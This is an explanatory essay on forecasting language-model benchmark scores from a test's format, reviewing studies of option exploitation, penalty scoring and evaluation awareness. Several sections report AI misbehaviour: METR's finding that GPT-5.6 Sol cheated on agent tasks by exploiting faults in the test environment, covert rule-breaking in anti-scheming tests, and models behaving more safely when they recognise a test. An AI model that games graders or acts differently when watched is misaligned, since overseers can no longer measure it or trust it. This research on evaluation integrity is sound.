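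A different preregistered claim about the questions failed. In that experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote practice scenarios resembling an evaluation, and the target model's behaviour in them served as the forecast. Showing GPT-5.5 the real questions first had improved these forecasts by 0.22 during development. On the held-back test data, the change was -0.01, with an interval from -0.11 to 0.09.

Forecasts for scenarios about blackmail and leaking even got worse, with the correlation falling from 0.56 to 0.27. GPT-5.5 closely imitated the format of the originals, including the email inbox, but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave.

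Practice questions written by a language model were poor predictors of accuracy by MMLU subject, with a correlation of only 0.01 without the real questions and 0.03 with them. This is a reason to avoid testing the target model on sample veterinary questions written by a language model.

Blandfort and Pawar also tested the format separately from the questions. On the development data, they gave six smaller models the exact rules of each evaluation, including what counted as the behaviour, but no questions. The correlation was 0.06 lower on average than with the plain description. Adding the questions raised the correlation by 0.24 over the rules alone. The rules alone helped only for accuracy, by 0.07. The result fits the view that the questions hold most of the useful information, although most of the evaluations had no conventional right answers.

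The models had no detectable advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also showed them the questions and asked how capable AI agents in general would behave. Those answers predicted the models' own results about as well as their self-predictions did, with a correlation of 0.28. A team can therefore ask any competent model to read its questions, and it gains little by asking the one that will take the test.

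### Results from other models

For accuracy by MMLU subject, Blandfort and Pawar's figures show how much more useful results are than questions.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's accuracy by subject |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description | 0.06 |
| The model, shown the questions | 0.43 |
| Average accuracy of other models | 0.83 |

Models largely agree on which subjects are hard, so a forecaster who knows how other models did hardly needs to read anything about the test. Ge and colleagues found something similar with coding agents. They split an agent's ability into one number for the model and one for its harness, then added the two to predict results for untested combinations. Using other agents' results on the same tasks, their predictions reached an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the upper limit of 0.949, compared with 0.852 for predicting each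 task's average success rate for every agent. But the method needs earlier results for both the model and the harness, and they warn that adding the two numbers may stop working as developers train models for particular harnesses.

### Results from other tests

A model's scores on other benchmarks also help predict its results, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos show with their table of published scores. Their method describes each model mainly by two numbers, one for its general strength and one for which kinds of task it does better on. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they used each benchmark's average as the prediction. A few very large errors have little effect on a median, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's mean error of 14.8 on EvalCast.

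They also simulated the release of a new model by fitting the method only to older models. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. The last figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the known scores count as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table, so revealing ten of them brought its error down to 0.5. GPT-5 had 67 scores, and its error with ten revealed was still 4.2.

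Some benchmarks are easier to infer than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested seven possible reasons, in each case starting from the assumption that the feature had no effect. They could reject that assumption on both of their error measures for three features:

- A benchmark is harder to predict if models' scores on it are widely spread.
- It is easier to predict if many models already have scores on it.
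- It is easier to predict if the table includes another benchmark with very similar results, meaning a correlation of at least 0.85.

Removing every other benchmark in the same category made no detectable difference, so the veterinary team might forecast as well from mathematics and coding scores as from medical ones. A benchmark's average score affected only percentage errors, and the other two features had no clear effect.

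Scores on two tests of factual accuracy, LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, correlate at 0.997, so running both on a new model adds very little. Two mathematics tests, Beyond AIME and BRUMO 2025, correlate at 0.994. A suite of safety tests correlated best with a coding benchmark, at only 0.62. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, is also among the five hardest to infer, so the veterinary test might be difficult to predict as well.

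Many of the high correlations are suspect. GDPval, a set of office tasks, appears to predict WideSearch, a test of search agents, with a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos explain that five frontier models' scores on almost any two tests will correlate if one model is better than another at nearly everything. Picking the best match from more than a hundred benchmarks raises the correlations further.

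Researchers had noticed this overlap earlier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos credit Ye et al. (2023) with showing that results on BIG-bench, an older collection of language tasks, were more than 95% predictable. A new benchmark, though, starts with no scores for any model.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also measured how predictions for a benchmark improve as more models are scored on it. With scores from five other models, the median error was 5.8 points, and a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time was typically 32 points wide. With 20 models, the error fell to 4.7 points and the range to 23. The first few results therefore give a reasonable central estimate but leave a lot of uncertainty, since a 32-point range could contain both 50% and 80%.

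They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. The names may have helped it reason about what each test involves or recall published scores.

### What a few pilot questions would add

The veterinary team could write a few questions before paying for all 500. Suppose the model would get 50% of the full test right. If eight questions are a random sample of the final test, the model's score on them will differ from 50% by 13.7 points on average. That is slightly better than GPT-5's forecasts from full descriptions, and it takes less than 2% of the questions. With 30 questions, the average error falls to 7.2 points.

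The description is still useful alongside a pilot because it gives a starting point, which matters most while there are few results. Averaging an eight-question pilot with GPT-5's forecast would reduce the mean error to about 10 points, if the two forecasts have independent errors of similar size that roughly follow bell curves.

A team can also choose pilot questions by how much information they give about a model's ability. Under the one-parameter model, a question's information is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the tested model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and less than 0.05 when *p* is 95%. Adaptive testing uses this rule to pick each question based on the previous answers.

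Ge and colleagues tested this with 30 combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified. Before running any tasks, they estimated each combination's ability from earlier results for its model and harness, with a mean error of 0.79. An error of that size would turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 69% or 31%. Without that starting estimate, a forecaster choosing tasks at random needed about ten results to do as well. After about 40 results, the starting estimate and the method of choosing tasks made little difference.

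Adaptive testing requires knowing each question's difficulty in advance. The veterinary team doesn't, so it would do better to choose pilot questions at random. But vets may begin with the cases they remember best, which could be much easier or harder than the ones they turn to after writing 300 questions. The team could reduce this problem by having each vet draw a few cases at random from the practice's files.

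A pilot takes more work for agent tests. Eight appointment-book tasks would need a working clinic system, simulated customers and software to check the bookings, and the team would have to build most of that before running the first task.

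## The view that models exploit the format, so the calculation breaks

A model can use the four options on a veterinary question to help find the answer, but the chance-floor formula treats them as a fixed condition of the test. Suppose a question asks how many millilitres of a drug to give a calf, and the model calculates 13 when the right answer is 12. If the options are 4, 12, 40 and 120, the model can correct its small error by choosing 12, the closest option. It could also start from the options and check which one fits the recommended dose per kilogram.

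Some researchers think that shortcuts like these make a calculation from the format unreliable. The calculation assumes blind guessing, but they argue that capable models use the format as information and so rarely guess blindly. They don't dispute the arithmetic.

### Measuring what the options add

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, asked 27 models the same questions with and without answer options. The questions came from 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and several sets of mathematics and economics problems. Eleven were reasoning models, which always write out their working before they answer.

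| What the model sees | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Accuracy without help from the options |
| The question and options, before it reasons | Ordinary multiple choice |
| The question first, and the options only after it has reasoned | Whether it can match its own answer to an option |
| The options alone | How much the options give away |
| Options that include "none of the above" | Whether it depends on seeing the right answer |

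Many multiple-choice questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options. Raman and colleagues removed these, which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. For benchmarks that normally have no options, they used multiple-choice versions, most of which took their wrong answers from mistakes models had made.

They call the extra accuracy exploitation. With $A_{MC}$ for accuracy with *k* options and $A_{FT}$ for accuracy in free text, they define it as

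$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$E = A_{MC} - \left[\frac{1}{k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)A_{FT}\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the chance-floor formula with free-text accuracy in place of *g*, so *E* is the observed score minus the score the formula predicts. If a model gets 60% of the veterinary questions right in free text, the formula predicts 70% with four options. If the model scores 80%, *E* is 0.10, which means free-text ability and blind guessing leave ten right answers per hundred questions unexplained.

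Raman and colleagues found that nearly every model beat the prediction. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them, and reasoning models tended to gain even more. Blind guessing explains only part of that gain. A model that goes from 50% to 85% would gain 12.5 points by guessing, which leaves an *E* of 22.5 points.

The three largest values of *E* belonged to reasoning models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, not to the strongest models. This is because no model can score above 100%, so *E* can't exceed (1 − 1/*k*)(1 − $A_{FT}$). OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% right in free text, which limits its *E* to 17 points on four-option questions, however skilled it is at using options. A low *E* for a strong model may only mean that its free-text score left little room for improvement.

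"Exploitation" is also a harsh word for some of what *E* includes. Suppose a model reaches 80% by ruling out two options on each question it can't answer. *E* is 0.10 whether it does so by knowing some cattle medicine or by using clues in the options' wording. Some models picked the option nearest to their own wrong answer, as in the example of the calf. This explained about 23% of the cases where reasoning models were right with options and wrong without them, and 86% of such cases for Gemma-3-12B, a smaller model from Google that doesn't reason by default.

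Errors in grading free text can also raise *E*. A program compared each free answer with the answer key, and any right answer it marked wrong would have lowered $A_{FT}$. If it did this for 10% of the questions, the prediction with four options would fall by 7.5 points and *E* would rise by the same amount, even if no model had exploited the format. Raman and colleagues kept only questions whose correct answers the program could read, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

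The team will publish the score the model gets with answer options, so a forecast of 70% is 10 points too low whether or not the gain is legitimate. Legitimacy matters later, when someone wants to know how the model will do for a vet who types in a case without answer options.

### Options without the question

Gains are harder to attribute to partial knowledge when the model never sees the question. When Raman and colleagues showed only the options, most models beat random guessing, and the weakest reasoning model outscored the best non-reasoning model. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 13 points above chance. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense that normally offers two options, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%.

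The options alone can reveal the right answer. A vet who writes one careful, qualified right answer and three hasty wrong ones leaves a clue, and so does one whose three wrong answers are all variations on the right one. The benchmarks whose options revealed the most answers were mainly those designed as multiple choice from the start. On some of the others, the clues pointed to wrong answers, and a few models scored below chance.

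Clues in the options account for only part of the gain. To measure the rest, Raman and colleagues subtracted each model's options-only score from its ordinary multiple-choice score. They compared the result with how far the model beat chance when it had to reason before seeing the options and then name a letter straight away. All but one of the models they could test this way still did better with the options in view from the start. So reasoning about the question and the options together adds something that neither provides alone. They conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-text ability if the model finishes its reasoning before it sees the options.

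If the veterinary team adopted that design, the chance-floor formula would probably fit better. The design is harder to use with reasoning models because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear.

### "None of the above" and harder wrong answers

A model that works by elimination needs the right answer to be among the options. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each four-option question with "none of the above". They replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. Random guessing would still score 25%, so the formula predicts no change in score.

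With the question hidden, the reasoning models' lead over the other models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. Part of the drop came from the reasoning models, which began choosing "none of the above" too often. They chose it 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests that they often treated the item as a trick question.

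With the question visible, most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than in ordinary multiple choice. In this case, they were selective about choosing the new option. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 avoided it on 94% of the questions where another option was right. But when the new option was right, the model chose it only 58% of the time and chose a wrong option the rest of the time.

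More and better wrong answers, which the designers of MMLU-Pro had added, helped less than one might expect. Raman and colleagues put the options-only scores for MMLU and MMLU-Pro on a common scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score:

$$\frac{k \times A - 1}{k-1}$$

On MMLU-Pro, most models without built-in reasoning scored 0.05 to 0.10. With ten options, that means an accuracy of 14.5% to 19%, compared with 10% from guessing. Nearly all of them had scored higher on MMLU, so MMLU-Pro's harder options did remove some clues. However, two Mistral models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models did from MMLU's. If the veterinary team pays for six extra wrong answers per question, those answers may not stop a strong model from using the list of options.

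### Practice with the format

Models can also score differently on the same format because some have had more practice with it. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this training on the test task. It differs from leaking the test questions into the training data. A developer who trains a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions teaches it how such tests work without showing it any MMLU questions.

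In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions. Given equal computing power for training, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both tests.

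A second experiment changed only the format. In a cloze test, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table shows how far newer models led older ones in each format.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |
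| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |

The questions and the answers are the same in both columns. A forecaster who applied the chance-floor formula to an accurate estimate of the older models' knowledge would have overestimated their multiple-choice scores. Some of these models scored no better than chance until they had practised. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention one likely cause, a strong tendency in small models to answer "A".

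Practice also made progress easier to predict. Without it, models trained with fewer than about 10²² calculations scored no better than chance on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, about a twentieth of that computing power was enough to beat chance. Computing power also explained 95% of the differences in accuracy, up from 63%. So for these models, unfamiliarity with the test caused some of the sudden jumps that others had attributed to all-or-nothing scoring.

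Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model on each benchmark's own practice questions before testing it, producing 1,464 separate models. They measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of pairs of models instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and for the two medical tests tau rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

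After equal practice, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. That would make forecasting much easier, since a model's rank on existing tests would be a good predictor of its rank on a new one. But the forecast would be for a model that has practised, and the veterinary team wants to know how a model will do as its developer released it.

The method is also hard to apply because it needs training questions, which many benchmarks no longer supply, and permission to train the model, which some companies don't readily give. Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Developers have presumably trained current models on plenty of multiple-choice questions, so the amount of relevant training may now vary more between models for unfamiliar agent tasks than for four-option exams.

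### Scoring that rewards guessing

Scoring rules can also reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a model that is 10% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.1 if it answers and zero if it says "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

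They propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the instructions should state along with the confidence that justifies an answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs λ points, "I don't know" earns zero, and the model has probability *p* of being right. It should answer when

$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A designer who wants a threshold *t* needs a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), so a threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. The preprint gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3. The classical correction for guessing is a special case. With four options, its penalty is a third of a point, which implies a threshold of 25%.

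To calculate this score from the format, the forecaster also has to know whether the model will follow the rule. Suppose the model is certain, and right, about 60% of the veterinary questions and would have to guess blindly at the rest. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it should decline the rest and score 60%. If it guesses instead, it gets 70% right and 30% wrong, and its score is 0.70 − 3 × 0.30 = −20%.

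So far, most models don't exploit the format. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, on three sets of questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%, below the 91% that even a penalty of 10 requires. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain followed the rule, given its stated confidence.

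GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was informative enough to improve decisions about when it should answer. When Wang and colleagues used software to apply the threshold to that confidence, the model's average result improved from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small changes in wording had far more effect than the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, 12 versions of four small open models declined an average of 20% of questions. Adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made them more cautious.

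Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told the models how likely a given answer was to be right and asked only whether to submit it. They averaged 0.04 on a measure where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it sharply. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would still have scored higher by declining every question.

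In the veterinary example, a model that declined 91% of the questions couldn't score more than 9%. The same penalty can therefore lead to a score of 60%, −20%, or 9% or less, depending on whether the model follows the rule, ignores it or overreacts to the instructions. This problem hardly arises under plain right-or-wrong scoring, because a model that nearly always answers behaves as the chance-floor formula assumes.

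Models might learn to follow such rules. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models can be trained to meet a stated confidence level. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found that models respond much more to a reward for declining to answer than to a penalty for errors, so a designer could also try presenting the same trade-off differently in the instructions. Either way, a forecaster would need to know how the developer had trained the model, and can't learn that from the test's format.

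### Exploiting the scorer

In agent tests, a model can sometimes earn the point without doing the task. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

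METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it counted those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
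| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For one model on one set of tasks, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may be too strict, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR instead judged the model's capabilities from the general trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

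A forecast based on the number of steps would have failed here even with the right success rate per step, because a model that cheats doesn't take those steps. The format does tell a forecaster where to expect trouble. A four-option exam with a private answer key leaves little to exploit in the scorer, while a test that lets a model run code next to the grading software leaves much more. But METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat, so two tests with the same format could still differ. A written forecast for the appointment-book test should at least say how it will count such attempts. (A model may also change its behaviour because it recognises a test, which is a separate problem.)

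### Whether a forecaster can correct for it

Those who still want to calculate scores from the format can reasonably reply that it sometimes lowers a model's score. The older models in the cloze experiment failed to show most of what they knew when they had to choose a letter. Raman and colleagues studied inflation, but they cite other work in which multiple choice lowers scores, and their own results include some examples. After Qwen2.5-32B had reasoned to a right answer in free text, it named the wrong letter 67.5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Llama-3-8B. *E* can therefore be negative, and a forecaster who raised every prediction by 10 points because "models exploit options" would make some predictions worse.

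A forecaster can also measure *E* and use it in the prediction. Before the vets write anything, the team could run its model on existing medical questions with and without options. If *E* were 0.10, the team could add 10 points to the formula's prediction of 70% and forecast 80%.

However, simply adding the same number of points can produce a forecast above 100%. If the model could answer 90% of the new questions unaided, the formula would predict 92.5%, and adding 10 points would give 102.5%. It makes more sense to carry over the gain as a share of the largest possible gain. With 60% in free text, the largest possible *E* is 0.30, and the model gained a third of that. On the easier test the largest possible *E* is 0.075, so the correction is 2.5 points and the forecast is 95%. This is the same as assuming that the model gets half of its guesses right instead of a quarter.

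None of these studies has tested such a correction as a forecast. The correction works only if the new options reveal about as much about the correct answer as the old ones did, and it requires an estimate of free-text accuracy on questions that don't exist yet. If the team's estimate of *g* could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.73, the corrected forecast ranges from about 67% to 87%, mostly because the team doesn't know how hard the questions will be.

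## Whether recognising a test changes the score

Suppose some tasks in the appointment-book test give the model a chance to hide a double booking from a pet's owner, and the team wants to forecast how often it will. In a real clinic, the model would hide 20% of these mistakes. When it recognises that it is taking a test, it hides only 5%. If it recognises 60% of the tasks as tests, the result will be

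$$0.4 \times 20\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 11\%$$

A forecaster who knew how the model behaves in real clinics would predict 20% and miss by 9 points. That error is the share of test tasks the model recognises, 0.6, multiplied by the 15-point change in its behaviour when it recognises one, so the error is zero if either factor is zero. Researchers disagree about both factors. Some doubt that models have much evaluation awareness (the ability to tell a test from ordinary use) beyond a sensitivity to how test questions look. Others accept that models recognise tests but doubt that this changes their behaviour.

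The forecast can still be right even if both effects are real. Most forecasters start from a model's scores on earlier tests. If the model recognised those tests as often and reacted the same way, those scores already include the effect. The forecast fails when the new test is easier or harder to recognise than the old ones. Even when the forecast of the test score is right, the team would be wrong to expect 11% in a real clinic.

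### How well models tell tests from ordinary use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best AUC as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

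Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The most recent of these models date from early 2026, so today's best models may well score higher.

These figures depend on how the researchers ask. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind some office and coding tasks, it almost never answered that someone was measuring its performance. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always chose a test. The figures also depend on which ordinary transcripts the researchers choose. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, and which model had written a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings.

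Asking a model directly whether it is being tested also draws its attention to a possibility it might otherwise have ignored. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. For the veterinary team, an AUC of 0.89 would mean that a model can usually pick out the test when asked, but it wouldn't show that the model thinks about tests while managing appointments.

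### Format or context

A multiple-choice question looks like a test no matter who sends it. If models recognise tests only by their format, a forecaster can estimate the risk of recognition from the format. But that risk could differ greatly between two tests with the same format if models infer the purpose of the exchange.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined this with probes, a common tool for studying evaluation awareness. As a language model processes a prompt, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from these numbers, here "evaluation" or "deployment" (ordinary use). Researchers had usually trained such probes on benchmark questions and casual chats, which differ in both purpose and layout. A probe could therefore classify every training example correctly from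 its layout alone.

Devbunova crossed the two properties to make four sets of prompts:

| | From a test | From ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Users' requests that a language model rewrote as test questions |
| **Casual format** | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of understanding dialogue | Users' original requests |

The rewritten requests are the most useful set. They turn an ordinary question into, for instance, one with four lettered options, without mentioning a test. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the original requests, because the originals were typically less than half as long and a probe could have used that difference to tell them apart.

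The probe read activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The first row below shows how it sorted all four sets after the usual training on just two of them. The second row is for a probe trained on examples from all four.

| Training | Benchmark questions | Casual test lines | Users' requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two sets | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
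| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

*Share of prompts that the probe labelled "evaluation".*

The first probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests "evaluation" but none of the casual lines from a test. When Devbunova had the requests rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation", so formal language wasn't the cause. Some early rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing those raised the share labelled "evaluation" from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the layout alone was enough.

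This is strong evidence against the probe as a measuring tool. An earlier study that reported high accuracy for such a probe may only have shown that benchmark questions look different from chats, which was already clear. The probe learned the easiest way to separate the training examples the researcher chose, but Llama might use other information when it answers, or might not use the distinction at all.

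The fall to 7.2% is harder to interpret. Devbunova takes it to show that a probe can learn context once format no longer reveals the label. However, the second probe was tested on new examples from the same four sets, so it could have learned to recognise the sources instead. Users' requests cover different topics from school science questions, and the MuTual lines are shorter than everything else. The opening line of a dialogue is also weak evidence of whether anyone is running a test, so a result of 100% on those lines looks more like the probe recognising the source than understanding context.

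In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to classify the same four sets of prompts. The best AUC was only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts from Needham's collection to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both called nearly everything in benchmark format a test, regardless of its source. These models therefore seem to rely mostly on format when asked to spot a test, although the largest had only 32 billion parameters.

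One paper compares six measures across up to 37 models, including recognition of test transcripts, the signal a probe can find, and changes in behaviour when the wording changes. If evaluation awareness were one ability, a model that scored high on one measure should score high on the others, but only one of the 15 correlations was significant. This may be partly because many of the models were close to guessing on some measures, and differences between models at chance level are mostly noise. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any single "awareness score", and a forecaster can't use a model's skill at recognising test transcripts to predict how it will behave in a test.

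### The reasons models give

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify 400 prompts and explain each choice. A larger model then sorted the explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the layout or artificial details such as invented websites. At around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons referred to remembering the benchmark or inferring what the questioner wanted to measure.

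The shift is smaller than the title suggests. Even the smallest models cited more than the format, since invented websites are part of a question's content. Remembering a benchmark is also different from understanding the situation, and the "larger" models are tiny by current standards.

Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. A larger model could react to the four lettered options just as a smaller one does, then write a more sophisticated justification. They partly checked this by calculating how much each piece of the prompt affected the choice. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of the text accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few obvious clues, but it compares only two models and doesn't show that the larger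 one understood the context.

Researchers can also check whether a model mentions a test without being asked. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, counted two kinds of remark in the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, those that treat the prompt as a test question and those that say the request may be meant to test the model's behaviour.

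| Prompts | Treats it as a test question | Suspects a test of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning problems) | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| Agentic misalignment (agents tempted to misbehave) | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

The familiar look of an exam question prompts the first kind of remark, which hardly ever appears on HarmBench, whose harmful requests don't look like exam questions. Suspicion that behaviour is being tested is a weak signal of a test, since it appears in real conversations at two-thirds of the rate on HarmBench, though some of those conversations may come from people who were testing a chatbot.

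Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any recognition that it doesn't write down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Donnelly and colleagues report that when the institute asked after each exchange, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only those remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

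Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a link between probe readings and models' own mentions of a test in six open models. A probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with a best AUC above 0.7. But its reading for a particular prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a probe pointing in a random direction predicted this at least as well.

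### Whether recognition changes what models do

The clearest evidence for an effect comes from tests of misconduct. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They counted covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds relevant information. They also added or removed statements in the model's written reasoning that it was being tested, then let it continue. Reasoning about being tested lowered the rate of covert actions. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence of causation, not just correlation.

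Aranguri and Bloom similarly found in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) that models that mentioned a test tended to behave more safely. For one model, Kimi K2.5, they showed that the mention itself increased refusals on a safety benchmark.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026). They compared an open model's answers that contained remarks about a test with those that didn't. They also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves, with or without such a remark. In both comparisons, the remarks had at most a small effect on the model's benchmark answers.

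The two results can both be right. Knecht and colleagues studied different models, and a covert action depends on a decision that one sentence might change, while an answer to a benchmark question often doesn't depend on such a decision. Both experiments change only what the model writes. A model may recognise the test silently whether or not the remark is there, and removing the remark will then make little difference even if recognition matters a lot. The experiments could also overstate the effect of recognition, because a sentence about being tested may remind the model of the rules, as a sentence about a strict supervisor might.

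In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on artificial documents describing how researchers design tests. According to Heidari and colleagues' summary, the models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested. So recognising a test may affect a safety score even when models rarely say they are being tested. It's less certain that these models were recognising tests, because documents about safety tests may also teach a model what a safe answer looks like.

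Another approach is to tell the model what situation it is in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings and measured how often the models complied.

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

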